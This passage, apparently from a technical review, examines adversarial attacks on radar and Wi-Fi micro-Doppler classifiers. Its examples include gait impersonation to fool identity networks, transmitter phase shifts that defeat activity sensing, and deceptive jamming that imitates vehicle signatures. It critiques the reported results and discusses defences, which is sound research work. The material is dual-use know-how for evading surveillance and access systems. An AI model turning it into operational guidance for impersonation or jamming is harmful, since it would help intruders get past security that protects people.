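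Mustafa and colleagues did not attack their classifiers, which take only five inputs. An attacker who could edit those inputs directly would have little room to spread a small change, but one who altered the signal could still change thousands of values. The entropies are smooth functions of the spectrogram, so an attacker could compute the support vector machine's gradients through them. The random forest has no useful gradient, so an attacker would have to query it or train a substitute.

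## Impersonating another walker

Czerkawski and colleagues counted their attack as a success whenever a network output the wrong activity. An impersonator trying to get through a door that opens for only one employee needs the network to output that employee's identity. Yang and Yang (2026), at Tianjin University, studied this harder task in *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*. Their networks identify people by gait, using differences in stride, arm swing and rhythm that appear in a spectrogram. In their example, the attacker wants a network to classify a recording of Alice as Cindy. The attacker doesn't know the network's parameters and so relies on transfer from a substitute (surrogate) network.

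### Why a chosen identity is hard to reach

Targeted perturbations transfer poorly even between networks that classify photographs. Almost any strong distortion can cause mistakes, but distortion alone is much less likely to produce one specific label, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on the 50-layer residual network ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks. An untargeted attack with momentum misled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 57.9 per cent of images. The targeted attack SU always succeeded on ResNet-50 but only 6.2 per cent of the time on VGG-16. CFM, a targeted attack that mixes in features from other images, reached 54.2 per cent on VGG-16. Neither targeted attack exceeded 0.2 per cent against an adversarially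 trained network.

According to Yang and Yang, gait adds two difficulties. People walk in much the same way, so their identities lie close together in a network's feature space and partly overlap, and small errors in an attack's direction then matter. Suppose Alice is impersonating Cindy, and Cindy's and Bob's features lie 10 degrees apart as seen from Alice's. An attack that strays more than 5 degrees towards Bob ends up closer to him than to Cindy, whereas if they lay 60 degrees apart, it could stray by up to 30.

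The details that distinguish one walker from another occupy only small parts of the spectrogram, where the swinging arms and legs appear. An attack that spreads its changes over the whole image uses much of its perturbation budget on areas that each network responds to differently. Those changes are fitted to the surrogate and tend to fail against other networks.

### Gradients guided by the other identities

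The Tianjin method, GAC-Attack, starts from a momentum version of BIM and runs for 200 steps. An ordinary targeted attack only raises the score for Cindy. Yang and Yang add a term based on how the surrogate classifies genuine recordings of her. They average its predicted probabilities over those recordings, which shows how strongly the surrogate associates Cindy with each of the others. If q_C is this average for identity C, and p_C is the surrogate's probability for C on the perturbed spectrogram, the attack minimises

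−Σ_C ln(q_C) · ln(p_C)

alongside the usual loss. Suppose the averages are 0.90 for Cindy, 0.08 for Bob and 0.02 for Alice. The logarithms give the three identities weights of about 0.1, 2.5 and 3.9, and minimising the sum pushes each probability down in proportion to its weight. Cindy's is almost exempt, so it rises as the others fall.

The researchers say the logarithm emphasises identities that are easy to confuse. It does give Bob far more influence than his probability of 0.08 would, but it gives even more to Alice, whom the surrogate confuses with Cindy less often. Still, using the plain probabilities as weights instead lowered the average success rate on the gait recordings from 35.5 to 31.7 per cent, and dropping the whole term lowered it to 31.5 per cent.

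The attack also uses two smaller adjustments. At every step, it picks another identity at random, computes the gradient direction toward that identity, and subtracts it from the update direction. Every 20 steps, it adds random noise to the update direction in case the search is stuck. Removing the subtraction lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.

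### Cropping to the important regions

The attack uses the surrogate's gradient to choose where to crop the image. After each step, it marks the pixels with the larger gradients, groups neighbouring ones into regions and keeps the three regions with the greatest total gradient. It cuts a window around the peak of each region, fills the rest of the image with background, and gives the surrogate these three partial images along with the whole one. The perturbation has to work on all four, so it cannot rely on a quirk in how the surrogate processes the full image.

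The windows can be large. Yang and Yang set their height and width from the gradient's entropy along each axis, which measures how evenly the gradient is spread, as a fraction of the maximum entropy. In an image 224 pixels high, a gradient spread evenly over a quarter of the height gives ln 56 / ln 224 = 0.74, so the window would cover about three quarters of the height. Part of the benefit may therefore come from optimising over several versions of the image at once, which Wang and colleagues list among the main ways to improve transfer. A single window placed using the gradient of the whole image reached 33.9 per cent, so choosing three regions more carefully added only 1.6 points.

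The starting method averaged 20.5 per cent. Cropping alone raised the average to 25.4 per cent, the gradient changes alone to 30.9 per cent, and both together to 35.5 per cent.

### Six people and seven networks

The researchers used an ultra-wideband radar, which transmits over a very broad range of frequencies, here 3.1 to 4.8 GHz. It was placed indoors at a height of 1.2 m and sent 368 pulses a second. Six people each walked straight towards or away from it ten times, starting 10 m away. This gave 4,755 one-second gait spectrograms. A smaller set of 835 spectrograms shows six people walking, running, boxing, jumping, crawling and sneaking. The networks had to identify the person whatever the action.

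Four of the seven networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16) were built for photographs. The other three came from radar research, although two of those were first proposed for hand gestures. The seven networks correctly classified between 95.3 and 99.2 per cent of clean gait spectrograms.

The researchers used each of the seven networks in turn as the surrogate and tested the resulting perturbations on all seven. They let each value in an image change by at most 16/255, the usual limit in research on photographs. They compared GAC-Attack with seven other attacks from that field, including SU, CFM and Dl, which uses a dynamic loss.

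On the gait data, GAC-Attack made the classifier predict the chosen identity 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for Dl, the next best method. On the multi-action data, it succeeded 32.1 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 per cent for CFM. The gains of "approximately 7% and 4%" in the abstract are therefore percentage-point differences between success rates of about a third.

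Those averages include the cases where surrogate and target are the same network, in which GAC-Attack succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time on the gait data. Without these cases, the gait averages fall to 24.5 per cent for GAC-Attack and 17.6 per cent for Dl. Random guessing would name Cindy 16.7 per cent of the time among the six people in the gait data, but would succeed only 0.1 per cent of the time among the 1,000 categories in the photograph tests. A 20 per cent success rate is therefore much weaker evidence of an effective attack here than it would be for photographs.

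### Which networks the perturbations reach

The table averages the study's gait results by type of network, leaving out cases where the surrogate is also the target. Within these averages, success rates vary widely between pairs of surrogate and target. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 made ResNet-18 classify the walker as the chosen person 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent for Dl. Those computed on MSF-Net, one of the radar networks, succeeded against ResNet-50 only 2.0 per cent of the time.

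| Computed on | Tested on | GAC-Attack | Dl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | another photograph network | 46.0% | 28.7% |
| Photograph network | radar network | 15.1% | 15.5% |
| Radar network | photograph network | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Radar network | another radar network | 30.1% | 29.5% |

The improvement comes entirely from networks designed for photographs. Against the three radar networks, GAC-Attack averages 20.1 per cent and Dl 20.2. This casts some doubt on the method's main claimed advantage, that it suits micro-Doppler data, and Yang and Yang do not discuss it. They observe that perturbations transfer best between networks of the same type, so an attacker would benefit from guessing the classifier's type.

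The results by pair for the multi-action data are less reliable. The 49 figures for GAC-Attack are identical to those printed later for a version without cropping, tested on the gait data. They average 30.9 per cent, which matches that version, whereas the study's table gives 32.1 for the full attack. The study seems to have printed the wrong chart. Working back from the table, GAC-Attack's success rate between different networks should be about 21 per cent on the multi-action data, against 16 for CFM. Each pair rests on about 141 attempts, so a rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of more than 3 points.

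### Near-copies in the training and test data

The accuracies above 95 per cent are suspicious because the spectrograms come from overlapping windows. A window of L samples that moves forward by s samples shares (L − s)/L of its content with the previous one. The study reports 90 per cent overlap. The number of spectrograms also suggests heavy overlap, since 4,755 from 60 repetitions is about 79 each, and a 10 m walk at 1.3 m/s lasts less than 8 seconds.

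Yang and Yang chose about one in six spectrograms for testing, at regular intervals, to reduce the chance of similar spectrograms landing in both the training and test sets. This keeps the test spectrograms apart from one another, but nearly every one falls between two training spectrograms.

Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, described the same problem in activity recognition from wearable and household sensors, where randomly splitting overlapping windows lets a classifier memorise data it is later tested on. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, have since found it in systems that locate phones in mines using the magnetic field. They treat the score from a random split only as an upper bound on performance.

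The Tianjin researchers retrained the networks on the first eight groups of recordings and tested them on the last two. Accuracy fell to between 72.4 and 83.6 per cent, so near-copies accounted for much of the original accuracy. GAC-Attack's average success rate rose to 46.8 per cent, compared with 36.7 for Dl and 31.0 for CFM.

Ordinary classification errors explain only part of this rise. The retrained networks misclassify about 21 per cent of clean spectrograms, so if those errors are spread evenly over the five wrong identities, about 4 per cent of clean spectrograms would be assigned to the attacker's chosen identity without any attack. The rest of the rise suggests that unfamiliar recordings are easier to attack because they lie closer to the decision boundaries. The near-copies had made the networks look both more accurate and harder to attack than they are. They do not explain GAC-Attack's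 lead over its rivals, which grew from 7 to about 10 points without them.

Even the stricter split uses the same six people and the same radar for training and testing. Activity-recognition studies can test on people who are not in the training data, as *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (2026) does with the Glasgow recordings. A gait study cannot, because its network has to identify the people it was trained on, but it can test on recordings of them from another day, in other shoes or in another room.

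All seven networks learned from the same spectrograms, so the attacker in this study has the target network's training data, including genuine recordings of Cindy, but not its design or weights. The study did not test an attacker without that data. When the Ghent group also withheld the training data in its attacks on gesture classifiers, success rates usually fell further. An intruder would have to use their own radar to record Cindy and her colleagues.

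### Colour images of people walking in a straight line

The attack changes finished pictures, so its success rates do not show whether a radio signal could carry the perturbations. The pictures are in false colour. Software turns each echo strength into a colour, so the red, green and blue values of a genuine pixel always lie on a single curve. GAC-Attack has extra freedom because it changes the three values independently and can produce colours that correspond to no echo strength. A receiver might remove much of the perturbation by replacing each pixel with the nearest colour on the scale, and giving the network the echo strengths directly would remove the extra freedom.

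The perturbation limit is also large in radar terms. The study's colour scale covers 80 dB. On a plain grey scale of that range, 16 levels out of 255 would be 5 dB, or a threefold change in power, and the limit would allow this in the strong echo of the torso as well as in the empty background. When the limit was halved to 8/255, GAC-Attack's average success rate fell to about 21 per cent, including cases where the attacker has the target network itself. If those attacks still nearly always succeeded, only about 8 per cent of attacks on other networks did.

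The perturbations tolerate some noise. When the researchers added noise to the altered spectrograms, the average stayed at 35.8 per cent with noise 20 dB below the signal and fell to 32.5 per cent with noise 10 dB below it. But the attack is slow, taking 1.25 seconds per spectrogram on ResNet-18 and 4.9 seconds on DenseNet-121, three to four and a half times as long as Dl. Each spectrogram covers one second of walking, so an attacker altering a live feed on that hardware would fall steadily behind.

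All the walking was directly towards or away from the radar, and Yang and Yang leave other directions for later work. A radar measures only the part of a movement along its line of sight. Somebody walking at 60 degrees to that line produces frequency shifts half as large, which squeezes the traces of the arms and legs towards the middle of the spectrogram. A network trained only on walks along the line of sight might not recognise Alice at that angle even without a perturbation, and perturbations fitted to her walk along that line could lose their effect.

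## Altering micro-Doppler in the radio signal or the moving parts

To use the gait attack on a working radar, an intruder would have to produce an echo that the radar's processing turns into the altered picture, but no such echo exists for most altered pictures.

### Edits that match no signal

The difficulty comes from the overlapping windows of the short-time Fourier transform. Czerkawski and colleagues moved their 64-sample window 16 samples at a time, so every sample falls in four successive windows and a recording of N samples becomes a spectrogram of about 4N values. An attacker editing the spectrogram can choose all 4N values independently, while one shaping the signal can vary only N.

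If an attacker tries to raise one spectrogram value by 0.1 and leave the rest unchanged, the closest change a real signal can produce raises that value by only about 0.025 and puts three quarters of its energy into neighbouring values. For a random edit of the whole spectrogram, the closest real signal also reproduces only about a quarter of the edit's energy on average.

After resizing, each of their spectrograms holds 16,384 complex values. A five-second recording has only 5,000 samples, so at most 31 per cent of those values can vary independently. If the network were equally sensitive to all of them, an attacker limited to real signals would face a moderate handicap, needing a change about 1.8 times as large as one who could edit the input freely. Most digital attacks would change when converted to a signal, but the overlap between windows does not by itself prevent an attack designed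 as a signal from the start.

When a network receives only echo strengths, or colours representing them, the attacker must also find phases to go with the edited strengths. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) calls this the irreversibility gap and proposes a method for recovering a signal from an altered time-frequency image. However, the networks it attacks recognise types of radar signal, not targets.

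The best evidence that a perturbation designed as a signal can work over the air comes from attacks on receivers that detect drones from the radio signals the drones transmit. These receivers also turn what they record into spectrograms. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) optimised a waveform by computing gradients back through the Fourier transform, and limited its average power to a tenth of the drone signal's. They transmitted it in an office, with the drones switched on but not flying, 3 to 7 m from the antenna. Five detectors missed between 71.5 and 100 per cent of the target drone's signals, compared with 0.2 to 9.6 per cent without the perturbation.

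Their windows did not overlap, so the fourfold constraint did not apply. They still found edited spectrograms hard to transmit, which they attribute to limits on bandwidth, power and hardware. Their result also applies poorly to a radar that detects rotor echoes, because the radar compares everything it receives with the pulse it sent, which tends to spread an unrelated waveform out as noise.

### A Wi-Fi transmitter that adds false motion

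Some systems recognise people's movements without transmitting anything. They record a nearby Wi-Fi router's signals after they have bounced off a person, and calculate a spectrogram from the frequency shifts. Loupa, Argyriou and Liu (2025), in *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, attacked such a system from the router's side.

Wi-Fi uses orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing, OFDM, which divides a channel into many narrow subcarriers and sends data on all of them at once. Each frame of data begins with symbols that every receiver knows. A passive receiver divides what it records by these known symbols, which leaves the effect of the surroundings, and then follows how that effect changes from frame to frame. If path l has length R_l and a Doppler shift f_l, the value for subcarrier k in frame m is, leaving out noise,

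Z[k, m] = Σ_l a_l · exp(−j2πf_k R_l/c) · exp(j2πf_l mT)

where a_l is the strength of the path, f_k the frequency of the subcarrier and T the time step. The attack multiplies the transmitted symbols by two further phase factors, so the receiver obtains

Z′[k, m] = Σ_l a_l · exp(−j2πf_k (R_l + R′)/c) · exp(j2π(f_l + f′)mT)

Every path now appears longer by R′ and shifted in frequency by f′. The added phase hardly changes within a symbol, so the router's intended receiver can still decode the data.

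Loupa and colleagues tried a constant version, with f′ = 100 Hz and R′ = 50 m throughout, and a random version, which drew a new f′ between 50 and 200 Hz and a new R′ between 10 and 200 m for every frame. The constant version shifts the whole spectrogram along the frequency axis without changing its shape. The random version makes the phase jump between frames, which smears the echo of each moving part over a wide band of frequencies. The total signal strength also fluctuates, because the receiver adds up all the subcarriers and the false path length changes how much they cancel.

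The experiment was entirely simulated. An 802.11ac transmitter with a 20 MHz channel illuminated pedestrians and cyclists in a 20 by 40 m area for five seconds at a time, and a five-layer convolutional network identified which were present. The table gives the network's accuracy for each kind of scene.

| Scene | Altered scenes per version | No attack | Constant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 2,000 | 76% | 22% | 0.5% |
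| One cyclist | 2,000 | 98% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Two pedestrians | 1,000 | 87.5% | 7% | 12% |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 2,000 | 90% | 15.5% | 15% |
| Two cyclists | 1,000 | 91% | 65% | 36% |
| Average of the five | | 88.5% | 22.2% | 12.7% |

The abstract's claim of less than 10 per cent accuracy refers to the random version and counts every scene equally. The network classified 790 of 8,000 scenes correctly, or 9.9 per cent. The 88.5 per cent accuracy without an attack is an average over the five kinds of scene, so the comparable figure under attack is 12.7 per cent.

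The 65 per cent for two cyclists under the constant version isn't evidence of partial resistance, because the network answered "two cyclists" for 5,170 of all 8,000 scenes, which is also 65 per cent, according to the full results in Loupa and colleagues' paper. It gave that answer about as often when the scene held one pedestrian. A likely reason is that adding 100 Hz makes a pedestrian appear to move about as fast as a cyclist. At 5 GHz, a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s straight towards a transmitter and receiver standing side by side shifts the signal by about 43 Hz, and a cyclist at 4.5 m/s shifts it by 150 Hz. The added 100 Hz moves the pedestrian to 143 Hz. Czerkawski and colleagues' networks had shown the same reliance on overall speed without any attack.

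### What survives the smearing

The random version pushed the network's accuracy below the 25 per cent it would have reached by always answering "one pedestrian". Its answers therefore still depended on the scene. It labelled nearly half of the single pedestrians "pedestrian and cyclist" and more than half of the single cyclists "two cyclists". Someone with the confusion matrix could replace each answer with the scene that most often caused it, and would be right for 3,210 of the 8,000 scenes, or 40 per cent. A receiver retrained on altered signals might do better, but Loupa and colleagues tested only a network trained on unaltered ones.

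This also separates their method from the usual adversarial perturbation. They chose the false frequency and distance after observing that those values sufficed, without using the network's gradients. Like repeater jamming of range profiles, the method would interfere with any recogniser not trained on it, but a recogniser can be trained to handle it.

A simpler remedy may be for the receiver to take the magnitude of Z′ for each subcarrier before any other processing. This removes the two added factors, because they have magnitude 1 and multiply all the paths alike. The magnitude still varies with the person's movement, because the moving echoes interfere with the direct signal from the router and with reflections from the walls. Such receivers are fairly common, and Argyriou had analysed one two years earlier.

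*Obfuscation of Human Micro-Doppler Signatures in Passive Wireless RADAR* (Argyriou, 2023) proposes two changes to the transmitted signal to protect people from being watched through their own router. The first makes the signal's frequency swing up and down by 200 Hz ten times a second. Limbs repeat their movements at most about twice a second, so the swing hides them, and in simulation the spectrograms of pedestrians walking at 0.8 and 1.5 m/s lost their distinguishing features. The second imitates a moving transmitter, and made a walker's spectrogram look like a faster walker's.

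Argyriou judged both methods from their spectrograms and did not test a classifier, so the 2025 study supplied the first accuracy figures for the idea. He calculated the spectrogram from the received signal for the frequency swing, and from the power on each subcarrier for the false movement. His derivation splits that power into terms that change and terms that stay the same because they depend only on the difference in speed between two paths. By the argument about magnitudes, none of the terms should change if the false factor multiplies every path, including those that bounce off walls, but his simulated spectrograms did change. A measurement with a real router and a receiver that uses only the power would show whether the false movement changes the spectrogram.

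Another weakness of the regular swing is that a receiver could reverse it by estimating its depth, rate and starting point, which describe it completely. Random changes from frame to frame are harder to reverse this way, which is a better reason to prefer them than the few points of accuracy between the two versions in the 2025 table.

### Borrowed signals and a radar's own

These methods need control of the transmitter, which an attacker can have only if the receiver uses a signal sent by someone else. A radar that sends its own pulses compares each echo with a stored copy of them. An outside attacker cannot add a false 100 Hz shift to those pulses before they leave the antenna, and so can alter only the echo.

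Argyriou notes that some passive radars have a separate reference channel that receives the transmitter's signal directly. A false shift would appear in both the reference and the echo, so comparing the two should remove it. However, these systems work best when the transmitter cooperates, and a person who wants privacy controls the router and can refuse to cooperate.

Someone who does not control the router can still interfere from outside. Argyriou describes an earlier system, PhyCloak, in which a separate relay distorts the Doppler information by transmitting at the same time as the router. The relay has to stay synchronised with the router. *OFDM-based JCAS under Attack* (Yildirim, Keskin and colleagues, 2025) studies false targets and deceptive jamming by an outside adversary in Wi-Fi sensing. These outside attacks are closer to what a conventional radar faces, and they have the same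 phase and timing problems described for range profiles.

### Noise against an ultra-wideband radar

The results of an attack on a radar that sends its own pulses depended on timing. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani (2022) used a 3 to 4 GHz ultra-wideband radar, of the kind a vehicle might carry to recognise what is in front of it. They recorded cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus over three months. The network took a single echo of 660 samples, so its input was closer to a range profile than to a spectrogram and contained no micro-Doppler. It classified 99.3 per cent of 294 test recordings correctly.

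With perfect timing, tiny perturbations of at most 0.002 per sample misled the network on 93 per cent of recordings using FGSM and 87 per cent using PGD. PGD is iterative and should do at least as well as the single-step FGSM, so it was probably poorly tuned. When the researchers delayed the perturbation by a random amount, PGD's success rate fell to 1 per cent.

A delay of one sample is enough to almost invert the perturbation, at least in the middle of the radar's band. The radar records 7.69 billion samples a second, and a 3.5 GHz wave goes through nearly half a cycle between one sample and the next.

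Guesmi and Alouani responded with a universal perturbation optimised over many random delays. They confined it to the band that holds 95 per cent of the power of genuine echoes, because a simple filter had removed much of the effect of an earlier version. This perturbation misled the network on 84 per cent of recordings at a limit of 0.05. Working on any recording, at any delay and through a filter therefore required 25 times the amplitude, or 625 times the energy. At a limit of 0.02, random noise misled the network on 17 per cent of recordings, while the optimised perturbation did so on more than 54 per cent.

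Adversarial training with a limit of 0.002 left accuracy on clean recordings at 99 per cent and weakened the attack when the perturbation was small. Larger perturbations and repeated ones got past it.

All these figures come from adding perturbations to recorded echoes on a computer. Guesmi and Alouani write that they tested the attack at several distances, and that it kept working if they raised the power to make up for the distance but failed without a clear line of sight. They do not describe the set-up or report success rates for those tests, so readers cannot check from the paper whether the attack works over the air. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's parameters.

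More recent work on automotive radar has moved to other kinds of input. *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers* (Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik, 2025) attacked a network that classifies targets from the scattered points a radar detects over a few frames. A version of the Carlini-Wagner attack severely degraded the network's performance with changes too small to notice. The attack changed stored points from recorded measurements, so it too was digital.

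### Imitating a vehicle's wheels and tracks

Jamming researchers were studying micro-Doppler before adversarial perturbations were applied to radar. A conventional false target copies only a vehicle's overall motion, so it has one Doppler shift, while a real vehicle's echo has several. On a tank driving at speed v, the hull moves at v, the lower run of each track is stationary on the ground, and the upper run moves forward at 2v. If the tank drives at 10 m/s towards a 10 GHz radar, the shifts are 667, 0 and 1,333 Hz. A point on the rim of a wheel passes through every forward speed from 0 to 2v on each turn, so the echo from wheels is spread across that range, while the echo from tracks is concentrated at the two ends.

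A single false shift at 667 Hz lacks this structure, so a recogniser that looks for it can reject the false target. *Deception jamming method based on micro-Doppler effect for vehicle target* (2016), from Xidian University, therefore added a vehicle's micro-Doppler to a false signal aimed at a continuous-wave ground surveillance radar. In *Deceptive Jamming Method with Micro-Motion Property Against ISAR* (2017), Tai, Wang and colleagues did something similar for imaging radar, giving false targets rotating or vibrating parts. The evidence for both methods comes from simulation, and neither appears to have been tested against a trained classifier.

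Like the Wi-Fi fakes made with a reflecting panel, such an imitation needs no knowledge of the classifier, but it does need a good model of the vehicle, which is hard to obtain. Liang, Li and colleagues (2013) simulated the signatures in *Simulation and analysis of micro-Doppler signatures of tracked vehicles*, partly because it is hard to arrange an experiment in which a stationary radar observes a moving tracked vehicle. If a jammer and a classifier both relied on such simulations, their signatures might match each other but differ from a real tank's.

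An imitation must also be consistent with itself. The upper track's Doppler shift must be twice the hull's, a ratio that holds from every viewing angle. The false target's distance must change at the rate implied by the hull's shift, or a radar that measures both can notice the mismatch. The Xidian study notes that a vehicle's micro-motion is obvious only from some angles. At 80 degrees to its direction of travel, for instance, all its shifts are about a sixth of their head-on values.

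### What rotors put into a signature

Changing the moving parts themselves avoids the problem of consistency, because whatever the radar receives is then a genuine echo. The cost is a much smaller choice of changes. The main frequencies in a rotor's signature depend on only three quantities: the number of blades N, the turns per second r, and the blade length L from hub to tip. The echo extends to

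f_max = 4πrL/λ

on either side of the body's own shift. If the window covers several passing blades, the echo breaks up into separate lines spaced N·r apart.

At 10 GHz, a two-bladed rotor with 17 cm blades turning 30 times a second produces spectral lines 60 Hz apart that extend to about 2,140 Hz. A three-bladed rotor with 25.5 cm blades turning 20 times a second produces the same spacing and extent. A classifier that relied on those two features could not distinguish the rotors, even without an attacker. A short window would reveal the difference, because two opposite blades flash on the positive and negative Doppler sides at the same instant, while three blades flash on the two sides alternately. The length of the window therefore affects which rotors a classifier can confuse.

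A drone's rotors have to hold it up, so their speed cannot be changed freely. With given blades, lift grows with the square of rotor speed, so slowing the rotors by 10 per cent would reduce lift by 19 per cent. A drone carrying a load of 20 per cent of its own weight has to turn its rotors about 9.5 per cent faster, which widens the spacing of the lines from 60 to 66 Hz and moves the edge of the echo from 2,140 to 2,340 Hz. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (2022) lists a study that distinguishes loaded from unloaded drones by their micro-Doppler. A network trained only on unloaded drones might mistake a loaded one for a different model because of this shift.

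The radar's pulse rate can exaggerate such small differences. At 1,000 pulses a second, a radar can represent only shifts between −500 and 500 Hz, and larger shifts wrap round into that range. A blade tip at 2,100 Hz then appears at 100 Hz. If the rotor turns 5 per cent faster, the tip moves to 2,205 Hz and appears at 205 Hz, about twice as far from zero.

Changing the blade material changes the strength of the micro-Doppler signal but not its frequencies. Metal reflects nearly all the power that reaches it. A thick slab of a typical plastic, with a relative permittivity of 3, reflects about 7 per cent, a loss of about 11 dB, and a thin blade usually reflects less. Since an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a radar that could just detect metal blades at 1 km would lose plastic ones of the same shape at about 520 m. Beyond that, the spectrogram shows little except the drone's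 body, so it looks more like a noisy recording than a deliberate deception.

### Gait, and the missing experiments

People can vary their movements more freely than a rotor can. Walking faster raises all the frequency shifts and quickens the rhythm. Carrying a box with both hands removes most of the arm swing, and a limp makes alternate steps unequal. Limb lengths stay fixed, though, so a person imitating someone else's walk can copy its rhythm more easily than the relative speeds of the thigh, shin and foot.

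How much such changes would matter depends on which features a network uses. Czerkawski and colleagues measured how much each of their activity classifiers' scores varied as they shifted recordings in Doppler or in time. For falls, shifting the recording by up to ten rows in Doppler made the score vary 36 to 44 times as much as shifting it by up to 20 steps in time. The scores for picking up an object and for drinking, which involve little whole-body movement, varied least with Doppler. The networks' reliance on overall speed therefore seems to extend beyond walking to other activities with a lot of whole-body movement. A person reaching for a cup from a moving wheelchair would add such a speed without intending to mislead anyone.

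That is ordinary misclassification, the only kind of evidence available for moving parts. No published experiment appears to have altered a drone's rotors, a vehicle's wheels or a person's gait to mislead a micro-Doppler classifier, or to have computed an adversarial perturbation against a classifier of rotor echoes. The physics predicts which features such changes would move and by how much, but not whether a trained network would change its classification, because the network may rely on features that no formula identifies, such as the flicker between rotors turning at slightly different speeds.

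With only three main quantities to vary, a researcher could start by simulating the echo for a few thousand combinations that still let a drone fly, running each through the classifier, and counting how many it misclassifies as another drone model or a bird. Any combination that succeeded would need a test on a real rotor, since real blades bend and differ slightly from one another, unlike the rigid, identical blades in the simulation.
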